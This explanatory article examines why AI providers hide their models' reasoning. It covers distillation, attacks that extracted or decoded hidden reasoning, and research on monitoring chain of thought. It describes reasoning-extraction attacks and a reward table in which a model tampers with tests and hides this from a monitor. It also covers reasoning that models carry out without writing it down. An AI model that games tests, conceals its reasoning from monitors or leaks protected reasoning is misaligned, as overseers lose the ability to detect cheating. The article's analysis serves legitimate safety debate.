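Anthropic says that turning distillers away has cost it "meaningful" revenue, involving trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens would cost between $1 million and $5 million at Haiku 4.5's prices, depending on the mix of input and output, and larger models cost more. The company argues that providers have an incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

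### What the 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic writes that "early evidence" suggests its new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's more exact claim that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

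The figure therefore covers only hidden reasoning. Attempts, fraudulent accounts and the collection of ordinary answers may not have fallen by the same amount. If a distiller gave up on the reasoning and collected answers instead, that would count as a success by this measure.

The range is also wide, since ten times as much reasoning gets out at one end as at the other. If distillers had been taking a billion reasoning tokens a month, they would be taking between 10 million and 100 million after the change. At 12,000 tokens each, 100 million tokens is more than 8,000 pieces of reasoning, not far below the 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model. Without a starting amount, readers can't tell from the percentage whether enough still gets out to be useful.

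Anthropic made the estimate from its own traffic, which no outsider can examine. To count the tokens that distillers extract, it has to recognise the distillers and work out when an answer contains hidden reasoning. If the new defences led some distillers to disguise their work better, Anthropic would miss more of the extraction, and the measured amount would fall by more than the real amount.

A large reduction is still plausible because Anthropic has restricted which models can read which blocks, and it also bans accounts and blocks requests, so an attacker has to get past several defences at once. But some of the reduction may come from distillers moving to other companies' models. Anthropic warns that its work could achieve nothing if attackers switch to less protected models.

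### OpenAI's November tests

OpenAI published the most recent detailed statement from a provider on 20 November. The statement describes a combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and action against the accounts involved.

In one of the newer safeguards, OpenAI checks the details of an agent's tool calls for hidden reasoning before returning them to the customer's software (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The software receives these details in readable form, so reasoning could leak there without appearing in the model's answer.

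OpenAI also tested how often attackers could make its models reveal protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The attacks succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that these are averages from the company's in-house tests and that GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

OpenAI's August repair stopped weaker models from reading stronger models' blocks, but the flagship model it released about a month later still revealed its own reasoning in more than half of these tests. The success rate of real attempts may have been different, because OpenAI's testers chose the attacks, and real attackers also had to avoid losing their accounts.

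The improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra is large. If each attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about two attempts on average to get a piece of reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and 500 to get one from GPT-6.2 Astra. Persistence would still help. With 50 attempts, the most that Panfilov and colleagues made at a block from OpenAI's models, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095

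An attacker with many accounts might accept those odds for a few valuable solutions, but probably not for thousands of routine ones. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because some wordings might fail every time, while one that worked might keep working until OpenAI noticed it.

The 0.2 percent also applies only to the kinds of attack that OpenAI tested. In August, a test of the July attack would have given a success rate of about zero, even though the route through compaction was open.

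## Whether providers should hide reasoning at all

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published when the company introduced o1 in September 2024, explains why it hides the model's reasoning. It lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, for example for signs that the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI wrote that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. It also did not want users to see reasoning that lacked this training.

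OpenAI admitted that hiding o1's reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers, and it gave users a summary.

### The providers' current policies

OpenAI states in its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, that it does not expose raw reasoning but that customers can ask for a summary. The exception is its open model, gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning, as a developer noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI could hardly have hidden that reasoning, since people can run the model on their own computers.

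Anthropic has shown customers less of its models' reasoning over time. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while customers who needed full reasoning from Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team. Other Claude 4 customers got summaries, with more detail in the first few lines. Anthropic calls those lines particularly helpful to developers who are refining their instructions. It dropped them with Claude Mythos Preview, and from Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get no readable reasoning unless they ask for a summary.

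Anthropic says it encrypts the blocks to prevent distillation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that a model trained on stolen reasoning may lack the original model's safeguards. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning readable reasoning by July 2026.

### Copying and dangerous content

The argument that hiding reasoning makes a model harder to copy is mainly commercial. It is supported by Anthropic's own tests, where student models learned more from full reasoning than from summaries. But it applies only to models that competitors want to copy, which may not include a two-year-old model.

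Hidden reasoning can also contain dangerous content that the visible answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to write only what manufacturers should do about it. A filter that checked only the answer would have found harmless advice, but the decoded reasoning discussed the methods thieves use.

This was one example on a subject newspapers have covered widely, so it does not show how much a criminal would gain from hidden reasoning in general. But the problem follows from OpenAI's policy of leaving reasoning untrained. If a company trains a model to keep dangerous details out of its answers but not its reasoning, the details are likely to appear in the reasoning.

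A provider could deal with this by filtering out only the dangerous passages and showing the rest. Anthropic already has a type of block for passages it withholds on safety grounds. The filter would run after the model has written its reasoning, so it need not affect training. But it would have to catch every dangerous passage, including any that a user deliberately tried to make the model write.

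### How training can make reasoning less informative

The argument about monitoring concerns what companies might do to their models if the public could read the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument, and its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations.

Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. They don't reward the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no particular reason to make it look good. The reasoning can then include things the company penalises in answers, such as a plan to cheat. A program called a monitor can read the reasoning, flag anything suspicious and catch the plan before the model acts, and monitorability is the term for how well this works.

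Suppose the company also penalises suspicious reasoning. A model gets 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, while tampering with the tests always succeeds. The company subtracts 0.9 points whenever the reasoning mentions tampering.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
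| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tampers, and writes about it in its reasoning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tampers, and does not write about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the penalty gives the model an incentive to keep quiet about the tampering. Under the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open tampering, but silent tampering earns the most, and a larger penalty would not change that. The company would see fewer suspicious thoughts and might conclude that the model had improved.

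Korbak and colleagues credit the concern to Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They add that the pressure can be indirect. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their opinion of the answer. Rewarding nicer answers may also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Over several training runs, even using a monitor to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks could favour models whose cheating it misses.

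A model can tamper silently only if it can plan the tampering without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it only tends to. Training can remove the tendency fairly easily, but written reasoning that the model needs is harder to remove, although the model might learn to disguise it.

A company that publishes its models' reasoning might then train that reasoning to look respectable. Korbak and colleagues warn that visible reasoning "could backfire" by creating pressure to make it look safe and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, but they make no recommendation either way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, goes a little further in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It declines to recommend public disclosure, so that developers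 are not under pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. Its members have a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

The argument's weak point is that publishing reasoning does not by itself change a model. A company could publish it, accept the embarrassment and promise not to train on it. The argument depends on predicting that companies would not keep that promise for long. This seems plausible for a company with lawyers and a press office, but neither paper offers evidence of a company giving in to pressure to train on published reasoning.

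### Training on hidden reasoning by accident

Hiding the reasoning has not kept companies from training on it. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that graders had been able to see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. These graders are language models that read a record of another model's work and score it, and the score affects the reward. Such access could create the pressure Korbak and colleagues describe.

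OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside the company, mostly agrees with the analysis. So a limited amount of this pressure may do little harm, but the evidence doesn't show what would happen if a company spent years deliberately making its models' reasoning presentable.

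Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for it, but notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning. The post also praises OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding the problem, and points to published excerpts of o3's reasoning. OpenAI's report shows that it did not avoid the problem with some of its later models. Outsiders who see only excerpts have to rely on the company to find such mistakes and admit them.

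Perhaps companies should train reasoning after all, but to make it more informative about the model's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards this and concentrates on the least informative examples. The method restored much of the monitorability that models had lost, for instance through pressure to be brief or to satisfy a monitor. It also made the behaviour of models whose reasoning was intact easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

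If this works on commercial models, pressure to polish the reasoning would be less of a threat, because a company could repair some of the damage. But a company that had polished its model's reasoning to avoid bad publicity might not want to repair it.

### What users lose

Users have objected to hidden reasoning since the beginning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called it "a big step backwards" for developers, who could no longer see how a model had handled a complicated request. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its developer would like to know whether it misread the instructions or misunderstood the project, and may not be able to tell from the answer alone.

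In 2026, a developer looked for Claude's reasoning in the session logs on his computer and found a 600-character signature with no text. McCanna complained in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the only key and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

Summaries help somewhat, and Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But Panfilov and colleagues found a "considerable number" of summaries that did not match the decoded reasoning. One presents a derivation, although the model had begun by stating the answer. They give no rate, so it is unclear how often a user would be misled. Even full reasoning would leave some questions open, because a model's written steps can omit some of what led to its answer.

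Panfilov and colleagues' more serious complaint is that users can't tell what personal data a model has written about them in a block, or how it affected what the model did. Anthropic now acknowledges that the blocks can contain private information not visible in a transcript. Its account check keeps strangers from using the blocks of its newest models, but their owner still can't read them.

The researchers ask providers at least to tell users when personal data enters the hidden reasoning, and to explain how they protect it. This seems reasonable, and a provider could do it without revealing the rest of the reasoning. It could scan the reasoning before encrypting it and attach a warning that the block contains, say, a password and a home address. The scan could run while the server handles the request, so the provider would not need to store anything. The scan would sometimes miss an item,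 and a user who saw no warning might trust the block too much.

### Whether outsiders would make better monitors

Panfilov and colleagues also argue that, commercial interests aside, users should see the full reasoning because many outside readers would oversee models better than a small group of safety researchers. They call this pluralistic monitoring.

Users would come across rare faults more often than a small team would, because together they read far more conversations. Suppose a fault shows up in one conversation in 100,000. A team of 50 people who each read 20 conversations a day would see it about once every 100 days. A million users who each read one conversation a day would see it about ten times a day.

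A company can reply that its automated monitors read far more reasoning than any group of people. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But a monitor mostly finds what its designers thought to look for. A pharmacist or an accountant might spot a mistake that a safety researcher wouldn't recognize, and they would have no reason to play it down.

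Most users would probably never read the reasoning, and some would report harmless oddities. Still, the July tests suggest that outsiders can contribute. In the weeks the attack worked, a few researchers found misleading summaries, hard-to-read passages and a harmless answer whose hidden reasoning discussed how thieves steal cars. Panfilov and colleagues write that other researchers could use the decoded text to check long-standing theories about commercial models. The providers may have known all this already, but outsiders had mostly been guessing.

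### What the leak adds to the argument

The leak supports the providers on one point, because the hidden text did contain useful training material and, in at least one case, information that the visible answer left out. If the providers had sent it in readable form, competitors could have collected it without an attack.

It counts against them on another. Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted blocks as a "vendor-friendly" measure that put users at risk.

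Readable reasoning would mainly have helped the minority who cleaned their logs, since most of the sensitive items also appeared in the visible text. Keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers would have protected everyone from the leak through the blocks while still keeping the reasoning secret. The leak is therefore a stronger argument against giving customers the hidden text than against hiding it.

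The decryption also weakens the argument about monitoring, which is that hiding the reasoning frees companies from worrying about how it looks. If they expect it to leak, they have some of the same reasons to polish it as if they published it.

### The options compared

| Option | Protection from copying | Private data in shared logs | What outsiders can study | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted blocks tied to an account and conversation | Good, unless the customer persuades the model to reveal its own reasoning | Strangers cannot use the blocks, but the owner cannot read them | Summaries | Programs that edit conversations need changes |
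| Storage on the provider's servers | About the same | The log contains only an identifier | Summaries | The provider keeps more customer data |
| Deletion after each turn | Better, because less reasoning remains to extract | Little or none, if the provider also holds the reasoning during the turn | Summaries | The model repeats work, which uses more tokens |
| Readable reasoning for older models only | None for those models | The owner can read and clean it | Older models | Competitors can still learn from older models |
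| Access for vetted researchers | Good, if the researchers keep the text safe | No change | Current models, for a few people | The provider chooses who its critics are |

A provider could combine several of these options. It could tie its newest models' reasoning blocks to an account, let vetted researchers read them, and make them readable a year or two later.

Anthropic may now find it easier to store reasoning. Customers with zero data retention are one obstacle, but Anthropic says it does not offer its newest models on those terms unless it expressly authorises an exception. Where it already keeps a customer's data, it could also keep the reasoning.

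Panfilov and colleagues suggest disclosing older models' reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 is a precedent, since it kept returning full reasoning after Claude 4 came out. A provider would have to limit disclosure to new requests, because making old blocks readable would let anyone who had copied a published log read the passwords in it. Disclosure would also come late for safety, because people most need to understand the models that companies are about to give more power. A company that knew it would have to publish the reasoning in two years might still polish it today, though probably with less urgency.

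Giving vetted researchers access to the reasoning avoids most of the pressure from publicity and would let outsiders check claims such as OpenAI's about its accidental grading. However, researchers may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result if the company can end their access whenever it likes. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, but only if the companies agreed or a law required it.

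### Changes since August 2026

Anthropic's documentation from late November states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The company has added a beta setting that returns short progress notes between an agent's tool calls. The model writes these notes for the person watching, and the customer receives a summary of each one, normally a sentence or two. The notes describe what the agent is doing but are no substitute for its reasoning.

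Most of Anthropic's other changes have made the blocks harder to use elsewhere. It extended its check on the earlier conversation to every API customer of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, including those with old accounts. According to Anthropic's documentation, several models may also ignore a block from another account if that account is no longer "in good standing".

OpenAI was still protecting its models' reasoning in November, when it counted every disclosure in its attack tests as a failure. Panfilov and colleagues describe Google's position only as of July.

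### Reasoning outside text

All these options concern reasoning that a model writes down. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model does part of its reasoning without writing it down, using a technique called recurrent depth or opaque recurrence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, describes Astra's use of the technique as limited.

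In a standard model, each token passes through a stack of layers in one direction. Korbak and colleagues explain that a result from the last layers can get back to the first ones only if the model writes it down as a token. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. A recurrent model sends its internal numbers through some or all of its layers again without producing any text. If it went through all 100 layers ten times, it could take about 1,000 steps between written tokens.

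Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he was "extremely concerned", although he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that OpenAI would extend the technique until a model did nearly all its reasoning this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that keeping written reasoning monitorable was a core goal of the company's research. In January, the Frontier Model Forum had advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else being equal, until researchers had comparably good ways of examining a model's internals.

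Reasoning that a model does not write down would not appear in a reasoning block, so nobody could extract it by the July method. A provider worried about copying might see that as an advantage, though no report suggests that this was OpenAI's motive. The provider's own monitors could not read that reasoning either, and publishing everything the model wrote would not reveal it.
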